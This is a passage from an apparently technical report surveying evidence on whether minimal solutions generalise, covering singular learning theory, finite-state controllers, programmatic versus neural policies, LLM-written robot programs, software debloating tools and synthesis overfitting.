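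This case rests mainly on argument, with some evidence that larger models lose more of their training performance when conditions change. The intensive-care results don't support the stronger claim that a simple model will do better after the change.

In this argument, Lukas defines complexity as the number of independent quantities needed to describe a model's core behaviour, so even a model with a billion parameters can count as simple if its structure leaves most of that capacity unused.

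### Simple without being short

A similar distinction applies to programs. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* points out that a function can be simple because many programs compute it, even if none of them is especially short. Suppose one function has a single program of 20 bits, and another has 4,096 programs of 30 bits each. If each bit is chosen by a coin toss, the chance of producing the first function is 1 in 2^20, and the chance of producing the second is 4,096 in 2^30, or 1 in 2^18. By that measure the second function is simpler, although its shortest program is 10 bits longer.

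Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes a related point about models with adjustable parameters. It deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its measure of complexity is the learning coefficient, λ. For a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings by how well they explain n examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

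n × loss + λ ln n,

and the solution with the lowest cost gets the most weight. As with two-part description length, a slightly inaccurate solution with a low λ can win while n is small.

In the simplest models, each parameter that affects the output adds ½ to λ and each irrelevant one adds nothing, so λ is half the number of parameters in use. Murfet (2024) showed in *Simple versus Short* that this kind of count can be misleading for programs, because a symbol protected by error correction adds less to λ than an unprotected one.

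The setting is idealised. A universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, reads a program's code from a tape and runs it for a fixed number of steps. Each time it consults a particular symbol it has a small probability w of misreading it. The cost of the symbol follows from how quickly such errors damage the output:

1. Suppose that the program still gives the right answer after up to k misreadings of the symbol. A wrong answer needs at least k + 1 misreadings, so for small w its probability is at most proportional to w^(k+1).
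2. In this model the extra loss behaves like the square of that probability, so it grows no faster than w^(2(k+1)).
3. The extra loss therefore stays below a small tolerance t for every w up to about t^(1/(2(k+1))). The exponent, 1/(2(k+1)), is the most that the symbol can add to λ.

An unprotected symbol (k = 0) adds at most ½ to λ. The symbol adds at most ¼ if the program can recover from one misreading, and at most ⅙ if it can recover from two. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) proves a version of this bound for many symbols at once. If there are d possible kinds of misreading and the program corrects every combination of up to C of them, λ is at most d/(2(C+1)).

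A longer program can therefore be simpler than a shorter one. A program with 100 symbols has a λ of 50 if each symbol has one possible misreading and affects the output independently. Suppose 30 additional, unprotected symbols let the program recover from any single misreading among the first 100. By the same reasoning, λ is then at most 100/4 + 30/2 = 40. A Bayesian learner with enough data will prefer the longer program, although a search for the fewest symbols would choose the original.

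One way to get this protection is to run the program several times and take a majority vote, but this takes more running time, and the voting mechanism can itself contain errors. Murfet and Troiani also note that nothing can correct a mistake in the last step, when the machine writes its answer. Their theorem therefore applies only to a chosen set of errors that the program can correct, and doesn't cover the complexity of the program when every kind of error is possible. The preference for lower λ is a result about Bayesian learning with a large amount of data. According to *Simple versus Short*, nobody knows whether the usual training of neural networks favors error correction.

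Even where it applies, the result concerns robustness to damage, meaning misreadings of the program's own code, while the inputs come from the same distribution as before. An example from Murfet and Troiani shows why the inputs matter. A machine with six rules checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. There are 30 ways to misread a single entry in its code. When the machine runs for two steps on each of the six possible strings of one or two letters, 24 of these single misreadings never change the answer. Some are harmless only because these runs don't reach the misread rule, such as the rule for what to do when the machine has already found an A and is looking at a blank square.

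Parts like that add nothing to λ, so Bayesian learning does not favor either deleting them or getting them right. A learner trained only on the normal running of the lamp controller, with no initial preference among the designs, would in effect fill in the illegal states by rolling the eight-sided die.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that there is a two-part code whose total length exceeds the best possible by λ ln n, plus smaller terms (in units of about 1.44 bits). The code gives a short description to any solution that occupies a large volume of parameter space, because such a solution still works when its parameters are slightly off, so they can be written with fewer digits. If λ is small because the solution tolerates errors, its description in this code is also short. "Simple" and "short" can therefore agree, provided that the language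 gives shorter descriptions to solutions that tolerate errors. The proof assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly.

To test the connection on real networks, Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's parameters to fewer and fewer possible values until its loss had risen by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Both quantities increase during training, which would produce some correlation anyway, and the estimates of λ depend on the estimation settings and probably differ from the true values. Urdshals and colleagues hope such a measure could help predict how a network will behave in new conditions, but their experiments only compare two measures of complexity and do not test that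 use.

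## Small controllers tested outside the conditions they were made for

The simulated ant that Bereza and colleagues used comes from an older experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *The Genesys System*, Jefferson, Collins and colleagues wanted to know whether evolution could write whole programs. They laid a trail of 89 squares that gets harder as it goes on. It starts with three right turns and a left, then has turns with the corner square missing and gaps of two squares, and ends in isolated squares a knight's move apart.

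They also built the five-state controller by hand. If there is food ahead, the ant steps onto it. If not, the ant turns right and looks again. If it has found no food after four turns, it is back at its original heading, and it steps forward and starts over. Every empty square takes five moves, so the whole trail takes 314.

This rule isn't specific to one trail. Given enough time, an ant using it should be able to follow any trail on which the next piece of food lies on the line straight ahead of the ant or directly beside it, as long as no other stretch of trail is close enough to divert the ant.

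The limit of 200 moves makes a more specialised controller necessary. After 200 generations of 65,536 ants each, the best evolved controller had 13 states and finished in exactly 200 moves. It makes the first left turn by turning right three times, and it uses one sequence of three states at four different gaps and missing corners. Jefferson and colleagues call such logic "exquisitely adapted" to the features of this trail. They also point out that the task did not require a general ability to follow trails.

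| Controller | States | Food eaten in 200 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made search rule | 5 | 81 |
| Evolved by Bereza and colleagues | 7 | 89 (finishes in 190) |
| Evolved by Jefferson and colleagues | 13 | 89 (finishes in 200) |
| Best of 65,536 random controllers | 17 | 58 |

The smallest controller in the table has the most general rule, and the largest can't cross a gap of two squares even with unlimited time. If smaller solutions were less robust, we would expect the opposite. But this is weak evidence, because a person wrote the small controller with trail-following in mind, and neither group reports a test on a second trail.

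Jefferson and colleagues also scored about 1.35 billion random controllers, each with up to 32 states. About 41% ate nothing, and the highest score was 81, which ten controllers reached. They estimated that the sample had a 36% chance of containing an exact copy of the five-state controller or its mirror image. Many different codes produce the same small controller, because the code for the unused states can be anything.

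John Koza made the ant a standard problem in genetic programming, the evolution of program text, using a different course called the Santa Fe trail. Kuscu (1998), in *Evolving a generalised behaviour*, argued that a solution to Koza's version is very likely to depend on that trail's specific features. He attributed this to the fixed test set and proposed the machine learning practice of training a system on one set of cases and testing it on another. Jefferson and colleagues did not reward smallness, so minimising can't explain why their ant was specialised.

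### Two states for any number of blocks

A much better test of smallness is a controller that Bonet and colleagues derived for a world of coloured blocks. The blocks stand in towers on a table, and exactly one is green. A marker starts at the bottom left and moves one cell at a time until it is on the green block. It detects only whether its cell is empty, holds a green block or holds another block, and whether the cell is at table level. Two states and six rules are enough:

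| State | Observation | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (searching up) | other block, at table level | Up | q0 |
| q0 (searching up) | other block, above the table | Up | q0 |
| q0 (searching up) | empty, at table level | Right | q0 |
| q0 (searching up) | empty, above the table | Down | q1 |
| q1 (coming down) | other block, above the table | Down | q1 |
| q1 (coming down) | other block, at table level | Right | q0 |

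The marker climbs each tower to the top, comes back down and moves one column to the right. When it reaches the green block, no rule applies and it stops. The planning software took about 21 minutes to find this controller, using a single problem with eight blocks and five columns. The rules work for any number of blocks and columns, in any arrangement, because they don't use the height of a tower or the number of towers.

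The researchers first derived controllers from several problems of this kind, and none worked for all arrangements. They got the general controller only after forbidding sideways moves above table level. A marker that can move sideways at any height has many more routes to the green block, including some that happen to work only for the towers in front of it. The restriction removed those routes from the search, which the two-state limit alone had not done.

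### How a limit on states can force a general rule

The corridor from the start of the report is simple enough to show exactly what a limit on the number of states contributes. In a shortened version with four cells (A, two blank cells and B), the task is still to reach B and return to A, and the controller may have at most two states.

1. As in the longer corridor, moving Right from a blank cell and moving Left from one take different states, which uses up both. Call them the right-going state and the left-going state.
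2. Suppose a move Right from a blank cell switched the controller to the left-going state. The robot would then always enter the second blank cell in the left-going state and turn back, and it would never reach B. So the right-going state must stay in force across blank cells.
3. Suppose a move Left from a blank cell switched the controller to the right-going state. On its way back, the robot would enter the first blank cell in the right-going state and turn round again. So the left-going state must stay in force too.
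4. The state therefore never changes in a blank cell. The robot leaves a blank stretch in the state in which it entered, whatever the length of the stretch, and the rules for A and B don't depend on the length either.

Every two-state controller that solves the four-cell corridor therefore solves all longer ones, so a search limited to two states cannot find one that fails on longer corridors. Bonet and colleagues also derived their two-state controller from a four-cell corridor.

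The argument breaks down if the test is a little easier or the limit a little looser. In a corridor of three cells, with one blank, a two-state controller can pass by switching to the left-going state after its first blank cell. In the four-cell corridor, a three-state controller can pass by going Right twice from blank cells and turning back after that. A third kind of failure is harder to detect. Give the controller two right-going states that alternate from one blank cell to the next, and a rule for B in only one of them:

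| Controller | States | Succeeds in corridors of | Fails in corridors of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns back after one blank cell | 2 | 3 cells | 4 cells or more |
| Turns back after two blank cells | 3 | 4 cells | 5 cells or more |
| Alternates between two right-going states | 3 | any odd number of cells | any even number of cells |

The alternating controller passes a test in a corridor of 1,001 cells and fails in one of 1,000. A longer test would not expose it, but adding a corridor of a different length could, and limiting controllers to two states would.

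So a limit on states forces a controller to generalize when the tests are demanding enough to use up all its states. This result goes further than the bound on short programs, which covers only new cases from the same source, but it also assumes that longer corridors contain nothing the robot hasn't already observed.

### What the observations contribute

If each cell of the corridor displayed its number, a two-state controller could have a separate rule for every cell, such as "in cell 3, go Right when outbound". It would then have no rule for cell 6 in a longer corridor. Because the controller would get its position from its sensor instead of its memory, a limit on memory would no longer exclude the special solution.

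Bonet and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. They attribute the generality of their controllers to replacing a list of moves, which is tied to particular time steps, with a controller that reacts to observations regardless of the time step.

Their experiments show how much the number of states depends on the robot's sensors and actions. In one task the robot must visit the four corners of a square of corridors. The controller had four states when the robot could move Up, Down, Left and Right, but needed only one when the robot could instead move forward, turn, and detect a wall in front of it. Both controllers work for squares of any size, so the larger one is no less general.

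Another task shows that the smallest possible controller can fail to generalise. The robot has to search a whole grid for a hidden prize, sensing only walls. The planner derived a single-state controller from a four-by-four grid, and it works for grids of any height but not every width. The researchers also let the robot drop and detect pebbles, which serve as memory outside the controller. With pebbles, a single state was enough for every grid size, because the robot could spiral along its own trail.

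Of the 13 controllers in Bonet and colleagues' summary of results, ten work for every size of their problem and three only for grids with one side fixed. These were selected examples, so the proportion is weak evidence about controllers in general. The researchers say that nobody can tell from looking at a problem whether its controller will generalise in all respects, some or none. *Automatic Derivation of Finite-State Machines for Behavior Control*, a shorter account by Bonet, Palacios and Geffner a year later, left guarantees of generalisation to future work.

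A later paper, *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (2021), makes the choice of observations part of the search. A general grammar generates a large pool of candidate features from the descriptions of the examples, and the method searches for the simplest policy over those features that solves a few small problems. It found general policies in several standard domains. It doesn't require the shortest route to the goal, because in many domains no compact policy is both general and optimal. The ant fits this pattern, because its general rule is too slow for the time limit and the controllers that meet the limit are larger.

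### New observations, moved exits and noise

The corridor controller generalises because a longer corridor looks the same to the robot. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (Patsantzis, 2025) describes two mazes where this similarity doesn't help. Their walls are identical, but the exit is to the left of a certain junction in one and to the right in the other. At the junction the robot makes the same observation in both mazes, after the same history, so a controller that turns left there can never solve the second maze, however many states it has.

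Patsantzis fixed this by letting the controllers have several rules for the same situation and adding a separate program that keeps a stack of earlier choices, so that the robot can back out of a dead end. On random mazes and maps of lakes, the extended controllers solved every problem that a planner with a full map could solve. The first maze alone would not require the extra rule or the stack. The extra parts clearly helped with a changed condition, but a designer added them for exactly that change.

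Patsantzis also looked for published evidence that finite-state controllers are robust to uncertainty and found none. The remark comes from a discussion of related work, not a systematic review, but it is relevant to Bonet and colleagues' claim that the corridor controller still works when the robot's movements are noisy.

Whether that is true depends on the noise. Suppose each move fails one time in ten and leaves the robot where it was. Most failures only delay the robot. But when the robot reaches B, the controller orders a move Left and switches to the homebound state. If that move fails, the robot is still at B, and the homebound state has no rule for B. The run ends there, so about one run in ten fails.

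A fifth rule fixes this completely: at B in the homebound state, go Left and stay in that state. Without noise the rule never applies, so it is redundant on the fixed test set. A search that minimises the number of rules would delete it, but one that minimises the number of states could keep it, because the controller has two states either way. The controller for the coloured blocks has the same gap. If the first move Down from above a tower fails, the marker is still in an empty cell but the controller is in state q1, and no rule covers that combination.

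This small example supports both sides of the dispute. Limiting the number of states produced a rule that works in corridors nobody tested, but the smallest version of that rule lacks a part that would have handled a failed move.

### Programs against neural networks

Researchers can test the question on larger tasks with policies, the usual name in machine learning for controllers learned from rewards. Several studies reported that policies in the form of short programs cope with new conditions where neural networks fail. A program is usually much smaller than a network, so these results look like evidence for small solutions.

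In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited four of these studies and changed how the networks were trained. One benchmark was a car-racing simulator. An example program for it uses a single if-then-else to choose between two standard feedback formulas, depending on the car's position on the track. In the original comparison, programs finished all four unseen tracks, while all three networks crashed on every one. But the networks had also driven faster on their training tracks. On one of them, the network's lap took 54 seconds and the program's took 61.

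Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the reason. They halved the weight of forward speed in the reward and left the penalties for drifting sideways as they were. The results for networks that had learned their training track were:

| Training track | Unseen track | Original reward | Cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | G-Track-2 | all crashed | 76% finished |
| G-Track-1 | E-Road | all crashed | 69% finished |
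| Aalborg | Alpine-2 | all crashed | all finished |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | all crashed | all finished |

Under cautious training, only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the first training track and only 4 of 15 the second, so the last two rows rest on four networks. Still, changing the reward while keeping neural networks as the controllers removed most of the difference that earlier work had attributed to the form of the policy. Slow driving isn't the whole explanation, because on Ruudskogen the cautious networks averaged 2:46 a lap, faster than the program's 3:19.

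The second benchmark, Karel, is a grid world in which a simulated robot moves about and handles markers. Policies trained on small grids had to work on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. One kind of network received the whole grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simpler one that received only the kind of sparse observation available to the programs, such as whether the cell ahead is clear, along with its own last action. Each cell in the table gives the average score on the small grid and then on the large one, where 1.00 is the best possible:

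| Task | Program | Network with the whole grid | Simpler network with sparse observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The simpler network kept a perfect score on four of the five tasks, and on two of those it did far better than the programs. The researchers changed the architecture and the observations together, so the table can't show whether the simpler architecture or the sparse observations mattered. The corridor suggests that the observations explain much of the success. With sparse observations, a large grid presents the same few situations as a small one, whereas a network that takes in the whole grid gets an input it has never received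 before.

The last action is also a form of memory. In the corridor, a controller without any states of its own could solve the problem if it had access to its last action, because having last moved Left carries the same information as the homebound state.

The Harvester results are a reason not to read too much into any of this. The network with the most information scored best on the small grid, and no policy of any kind could do the task on the large one. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that a fairer test of programs would use problems that call for structures networks struggle to learn, such as a stack. That would test whether the form suits the task rather than the effect of size, because a program with a stack need not be small.

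In a robotics comparison, by contrast, the smaller controller did worse on one task. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-REAL*, used agents built on GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, to write control programs for a two-armed robot. The agents tested their programs, examined the failures and revised the code. The finished programs run without the language model, and they worked for seven of eight physical tasks. On the eighth, plugging in a network cable, the fixed program failed in all four recorded attempts, while a version in which the language model made decisions in between the programmed movements succeeded in 10 of 17.

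The second controller is far larger than the first, and it did better where the program's own routines were not enough. But the attempts came from a development record rather than a planned trial, and people made some checks during the pauses between movements. If both versions had the same chance of success, a split at least this favourable to the larger one would occur by luck about one time in 18.

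Only the corridor comparison varied size alone, and the corridor is a toy problem. Its two searches differed only in whether they were limited to two states or three. The racing experiment changed the reward, the Karel experiment changed both the architecture and the inputs, and the cable experiment added a language model with all its training.

### Variation in training

Training variation, which means deliberately varying the problems or environments used to select a solution, is a rival explanation for much of this evidence. In the corridor, it can have the same effect as a limit on states. The controller that alternates between two right-going states passes any test with an odd number of cells. Adding one corridor with an even number of cells to the tests makes it fail, without any limit on its size.

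Testing a controller on several corridor lengths does not guarantee that it will work on others. If the tests include every length from 4 to 10 cells, a controller with enough states can pass by going Right until it has crossed eight blank cells and turning back if it meets a ninth. That controller would fail in an 11-cell corridor. The more states a search allows, the more lengths the tests must include. When the search allowed at most two states, a single four-cell corridor was enough.

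Varying the test runs can also make the smallest solution larger, which a limit on size can't do. If some runs include failed moves, even the smallest corridor controller that passes needs the fifth rule, just as a stricter specification would require the lamp controller's recovery gate.

Researchers who evolve controllers have long used this idea. In 1994 Craig Reynolds added noise to the evolution of obstacle avoidance to get robust solutions. Later in the decade, Nick Jakobi made variation the basis of what he called minimal simulations, where "minimal" describes the simulation, not the controller. These model only the few features of the world that a controller is supposed to rely on and vary everything else at random from trial to trial, so a controller that exploits an accident of the simulation gets a poor score. Domain randomisation applies the same principle to neural networks, for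 example by varying the colours, lighting, friction and object weights in a simulated scene. Neither minimal simulations nor domain randomisation requires a small controller.

Wang and colleagues tested a different way of introducing variation, which was to describe it to the agents. The agents first wrote programs for 32 simulated tasks, with instructions to do as well as possible on hidden test scenarios. The researchers then gave them images and exact figures for the limits of the workspace and the range of possible target positions and orientations, and the agents continued to experiment and revise. The researchers then tested both versions of each program on the same held-out scenarios.

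The average success rate rose in all five task categories, by between 11.4 and 36.6 percentage points. A program for stacking bowls went from 0% to 86.4%, and one for fastening screws from 9.1% to 81.8%. In total, 28 programs improved, three stayed the same, and one, for swapping blocks, fell from 68.2% to 59.1%.

The comparison has a serious confound, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The second version of each program was produced with the description of the variation, but also after further exploration and revision. Some of the improvement would probably have come from the extra work alone. Separating the two effects would require a third group of programs, produced with the same additional exploration but without the description.

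The paper's arithmetic is also inconsistent elsewhere. It reports an overall success rate of about 84% on the full benchmark as an equal average of five groups, but gives 74%, 56% and 41% for three of them. Even with perfect scores in the other two, the average could not exceed about 74%. For the results before and after the description, the text quotes averages for two categories, and these do match the figures for individual tasks.

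Wang and colleagues don't compare the lengths of the programs before and after. The more robust programs would be longer if the agents handled the wider range by adding special cases, but a program could have become more robust without growing if the agents replaced a fixed position with a measurement from the camera.

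## Programs cut down or generated to pass a fixed set of tests

Debloating comes close to directly testing whether smaller solutions are less robust. A debloating tool takes a working program and a set of tests for the wanted features, then deletes code that isn't needed to pass the tests. Researchers can then give both the original and the smaller program an input that was not among the tests and see whether only the smaller one fails.

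### How the tools choose what to delete

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a tool called Chisel. It takes a program and a script that returns "pass" or "fail" for any cut-down version. No known method finds the smallest passing version of a large program in a reasonable time, so Chisel settles for a 1-minimal one. It builds on an older procedure called delta debugging:

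1. Divide the program into pieces, two to begin with, and test each piece by itself. If one passes, discard everything else and start again on that piece.
2. If none passes, test the program with each piece left out in turn. If one of these versions passes, leave that piece out for good.
3. If nothing passes, cut the pieces in half and repeat. Stop when every piece is a single element and none can go.

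In Heo and colleagues' example, a program has eight functions, but its main function calls only f1 and never uses the other six. Delta debugging needs 16 trials to reduce the program to the main function and f1. Chisel needs 10, because it fits a decision tree to the results so far and first tries the versions that the tree predicts will pass. After six trials, the tree correctly predicts that a version passes only if it has both functions.

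Coverage-based tools run the tests and delete every line that doesn't run. Chisel also deletes lines that run but make no difference to the result. Heo and colleagues applied it to ten Unix utilities, command-line programs for jobs such as sorting text and compressing files. A coverage-based tool would have kept 23,681 of the utilities' 61,151 lines, because those lines ran in tests of the wanted features. Chisel kept 6,305, about a quarter as many.

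### Two checks in one program

Yuan, Leng and colleagues, in *Studying and Improving the Soundness of Input-Based Feature-Oriented Debloating*, show how such a tool can damage `date`, a utility that can turn a description of a time into a standard date. The original program handles a description in three steps:

1. One function reads the text and reports whether it describes a valid date.
2. If it doesn't, the program prints an error message and exits.
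3. If it does, another function displays the date. Before reading the date from memory, this function checks whether the pointer to it is null, meaning that it points to nothing. If so, it returns a question mark.

Every date in the tests was valid, so the error message never appeared and the pointer was never null. Existing tools therefore deleted both checks. Given an invalid date, the smaller program continues to the display function, follows the null pointer and crashes.

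Either check alone would have prevented this crash, so the tool could have safely deleted one of them, at least for this input. It deleted both because the tests still passed without them.

### How many faults deletion adds

To find out how common such faults are, Yuan and colleagues applied seven debloating tools to 18 programs, mostly command-line utilities, in a study published in 2026. They then attacked the results with three fuzzers, which are programs that generate large numbers of altered inputs. An input revealed a new fault only if the smaller program crashed on it and the original did not, and repeated crashes by the same route counted once. The averages per program for six of the tools were:

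| Tool | What it keeps | Lines removed | New faults | New faults on wanted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel | a 1-minimal program | 71% | 86 | 62 |
| Blade | the result of a faster delta-debugging search | 68% | 70 | 35 |
| Cov | lines the tests run | 55% | 93 | 48 |
| CovF | the same, plus lines that crash-causing inputs run | 50% | 53 | 27 |
| CovEH | the same as Cov, plus recognisable error handling and pointer checks | 46% | 54 | 29 |
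| CovA | the same as Cov, plus code that seems related to the wanted features | 37% | 49 | 15 |

The last column covers faults whose triggering input used the same command-line options as one of the tests but different file contents. Its average is about 35, so many of the faults affected jobs that the smaller program was supposed to do.

These results support the weak claim, that minimising a program can delete protection the tests never exercise. They don't show that each further cut makes a program worse, since Blade removed more code than Cov but introduced fewer faults. The counts also measure the number of distinct ways to crash a program, not how often a user would encounter a crash. Fuzzers search for inputs that cause crashes, and half of the faults were in fewer than 4% of the functions, typically those with many branches for special cases.

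Ordinary inputs that exercise the wanted features but were not used in the debloating are a better guide to everyday use. Programs debloated with Cov gave the same output as the originals on only 45% of these inputs, and those debloated with CovA did so on 66%.

### Refusing an input and handling it

Putting back all the deleted checks would undo much of the reduction. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, BlockAug, instead adds two statements to each branch that a coverage-based tool has emptied, one to print a warning and one to end the program. Given an invalid date, `date` would then stop with a message instead of crashing.

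For the four coverage-based tools, the average number of new faults fell from 62.5 to 1.0. The extra statements amounted to about 6% of the original program's size. The debloated program was only about half as large as the original, so they made it about 11% larger.

The stops also prevented wrong answers. On inputs for features nobody had asked to keep, the debloated programs gave incorrect output 69% of the time without BlockAug and 0.16% of the time with it.

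But stopping the program at deleted branches reduced the proportion of correct outputs on unseen inputs for wanted features from 51% to 45%. Some of these branches had contained nothing important, such as a jump back to the start of a loop that the program would have repeated anyway. Leaving such a branch empty does no harm, but stopping there ends a run that would have succeeded. The programs therefore became slightly less robust to new conditions, if robustness means continuing to work, although their failures became much less dangerous.

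Stopping a program can also cause harm. A compression program that stops halfway may leave a half-written file, and an abrupt exit from bash, a program that runs other commands, can make its next run crash. Yuan and colleagues developed a way to undo changes to files, but some changes can't be undone.

The statements BlockAug adds never run on the tests, so they are redundant, and a search for the smallest passing program would delete them. CovA and BlockAug both add code to Cov's version. CovA adds back about 18% of the original program's lines and reduces the number of new faults from 93 to 49, while BlockAug adds about 9% and reduces the number to below one. BlockAug prevents more crashes with less code because it adds statements exactly where execution would otherwise reach missing code, although CovA's version handles more inputs correctly.

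### Guessing what else a feature needs

Razor, which Qian, Hu and colleagues (2019) describe in *RAZOR*, tries to handle more inputs as well as refusing the rest. It works on compiled programs, records which code runs in the tests, and uses one of four rules to decide what else to keep. Each rule allows everything that the one before it does:

- The most cautious rule allows new jumps, but only to code that has already run.
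- The next also allows a detour that rejoins the recorded path without calling any function.
- A more generous rule lets the detour call the program's own functions, and library functions that have already run.
- The most generous rule allows new library functions of a similar kind to those that ran, such as a square root where the program has already used a logarithm.

Any attempt to enter other deleted code leads to a handler that stops the program.

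Qian and colleagues tested the ten utilities on new inputs that used the same options as the original tests. Without the rules, every utility failed on some inputs, and `grep`, which searches text, failed on all 38. With the most generous rule, none failed, and the average share of code removed fell only from about 79% to 66%. They also cut down the Firefox browser using 25 websites and tested it on 25 others. The reduced browser failed on 13 without the rules and on none with the third rule, while the share of code removed fell from 68% to 60%.

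Yuan and colleagues got a much worse result, finding that 69% of fuzzed inputs crashed Razor's programs. Some of the difference comes from the inputs, since Qian and colleagues used ordinary variations on a task and fuzzers produce strange ones. Yuan and colleagues also could not trace Razor's crashes with their usual tools, so their figure may include some deliberate stops.

Seven of Chisel's ten versions of the same utilities failed at least one of the given tests. Qian and colleagues attribute this partly to Chisel's test script, which counted runs that took too long as successes and discarded the program's printed output. A version of `gzip` stuck in an endless loop could therefore pass, and so could a version of `grep` that found the right lines but never printed them.

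Better tests can correct this. In Heo and colleagues' own trial with `grep`, Chisel deleted code that enlarges a buffer when it is full, because every test input fit. A fuzzer found inputs that crashed the program within ten minutes. With those inputs added to the tests, Chisel kept the code, and the fuzzer found no more crashes in three days.

### Comparing the tools with careful human work

Tests can't show how much of a program its wanted features really need. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, therefore debloated 11 programs by hand. Two people worked through each program independently and agreed almost completely. Their versions kept an average of 54% of the original lines. The researchers then measured the tools against these versions:

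| Tool | Needed lines removed | Unneeded lines kept |
|---|---|---|
| Blade | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | 29% | 57% |

These figures depend on what the annotators counted as needed. They included error handling that supported the chosen feature, even if no test had run it. Someone who cared only about successful runs would have counted less code as needed and found fewer wrong removals.

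Some of the removed code is nearly impossible to reach with ordinary tests. One example is the error message that `mkdir`, which creates folders, prints when the operating system fails to create one. If the cause is a failing disk, no input to the program can trigger the message, so a test would have to tamper with the computer. In `sort`, Blade deleted the locks that prevent parallel parts of the program from changing the same list at once. Without them, the program can work many times before unlucky timing makes it fail.

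While debloating `rm`, which deletes files, Blade removed a guard that makes the program skip the entries in each folder that refer to the folder itself and to its parent. When Blade ran the tests, the reduced `rm` deleted the folder of essential programs in the isolated environment where Blade was running, and the debloating process crashed.

Keeping more code can also be dangerous. CovA cut `gzip` down to decompression but left fragments of the compression code in place. When used to compress a file, that version deleted the file without producing a compressed one. It would have been safer with either all of the compression code or none of it.

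Other tools analyze the program's code instead of running tests. The user fixes the program's settings in advance, and the tool removes code that it determines can't run with those settings. Bilal and colleagues found that three such tools wrongly removed at most 6% of the needed functions on average, but kept between 66% and 85% of the unneeded ones. When Yuan and colleagues fuzzed programs reduced by one of these tools, Occam, 1% of the inputs caused crashes, compared with 31% for CovA under the same settings. Occam's approach resembles merging equivalent states in the digit-reading machine, which changed none of the machine's outputs.

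### The security case for less code

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed economy of mechanism among their principles for secure systems. Under this principle, designers should keep a protection mechanism as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that ordinary use doesn't include attempts at improper access, so it won't reveal errors that allow such access. People have to find those errors by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short.

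Tests leave most of a program's behaviour unexamined. This is the basis of the case against minimal solutions, but it can also be a reason to remove code, because code may give an attacker a way in if nobody knows how it behaves in untested situations. Deleting a feature reduces the program's attack surface, which is the security engineers' term for the parts of a system that an attacker can reach.

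Chisel's results give the argument some support. An automatic checker issued 5,298 warnings about possible memory errors in the original ten utilities and 243 in the reduced ones. The 243 were few enough for Heo and colleagues to check by hand, and every one was a false alarm. Each utility also had a known vulnerability, and Chisel removed it in six of the ten.

One of the six was in `tar`, which packs and unpacks archives. An attacker could prepare an archive containing a file whose name led through a parent folder to the system's password file. An administrator who tried to extract only a harmless message file would then overwrite the passwords. The original program's code for cleaning up such names was faulty. Chisel removed that code, along with the ability to overwrite existing files, because the tests needed neither. A coverage-based tool, which deletes less, would have kept the faulty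 code because it ran in the tests, and the attack would still have worked.

Qian and colleagues later looked at a longer list of known vulnerabilities in the same utilities, including some that developers had already fixed:

| Tool | Vulnerabilities removed | Fixed vulnerabilities brought back |
|---|---|---|
| Chisel | 6 | 3 |
| Razor | 4 | 0 |

Chisel reintroduced two vulnerabilities in `bzip2` and one in `grep` by deleting their patches. A patch may consist of a check that takes effect only on hostile input, so tests of normal use would still pass without it. Deleting code that the tests don't need can remove vulnerabilities, but it can also remove the checks that guard against them.

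Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, doubt that the number of vulnerabilities removed is a good measure of debloating. Installing a patch for a known vulnerability is usually easier and less risky than debloating. Debloating helps against an unknown vulnerability only if it happens to be in unwanted code, and nobody can tell whether it is.

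They have similar doubts about counting "gadgets", short fragments of existing code that an attacker can string together to make a program do something else. Chisel removed 66% of these on average. But an attacker needs only enough suitable gadgets for one attack, and debloating can create new ones as it rearranges the code.

Brown and colleagues tried ten debloating tools on 20 programs, and only 13% of the attempts produced a program that was both correct and robust. Security usually improved little by their measures. Their group had developed two of the ten tools, so they had no obvious motive to make debloating look bad.

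The principle of economy doesn't depend on these tools. Saltzer and Schroeder were advising people who understand a mechanism's purpose and can leave out features while keeping the checks on the rest. They also recommended that a system refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. BlockAug applies much the same rule to deleted code, which makes the program slightly larger.

### Programs generated from examples

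Program synthesis builds a program from scratch to match examples or a logical specification. Suppose a synthesiser has to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and its examples are (1, 3) → 3 and (2, 7) → 7. The shortest rule that fits both examples is "return the second number". A third example, (5, 4) → 5, rules that out, and the program now needs a comparison.

Padhi, Millstein, Nori and Sharma (2019) studied this kind of overfitting in *Overfitting in Synthesis*. The synthesisers they examined repeatedly propose a program that fits the current examples. A checker compares each program with the full specification, and any input it finds on which the program fails becomes a new example. Overfitting slows these synthesisers more than it makes their final programs incorrect, because the checker rejects programs that fit only the examples.

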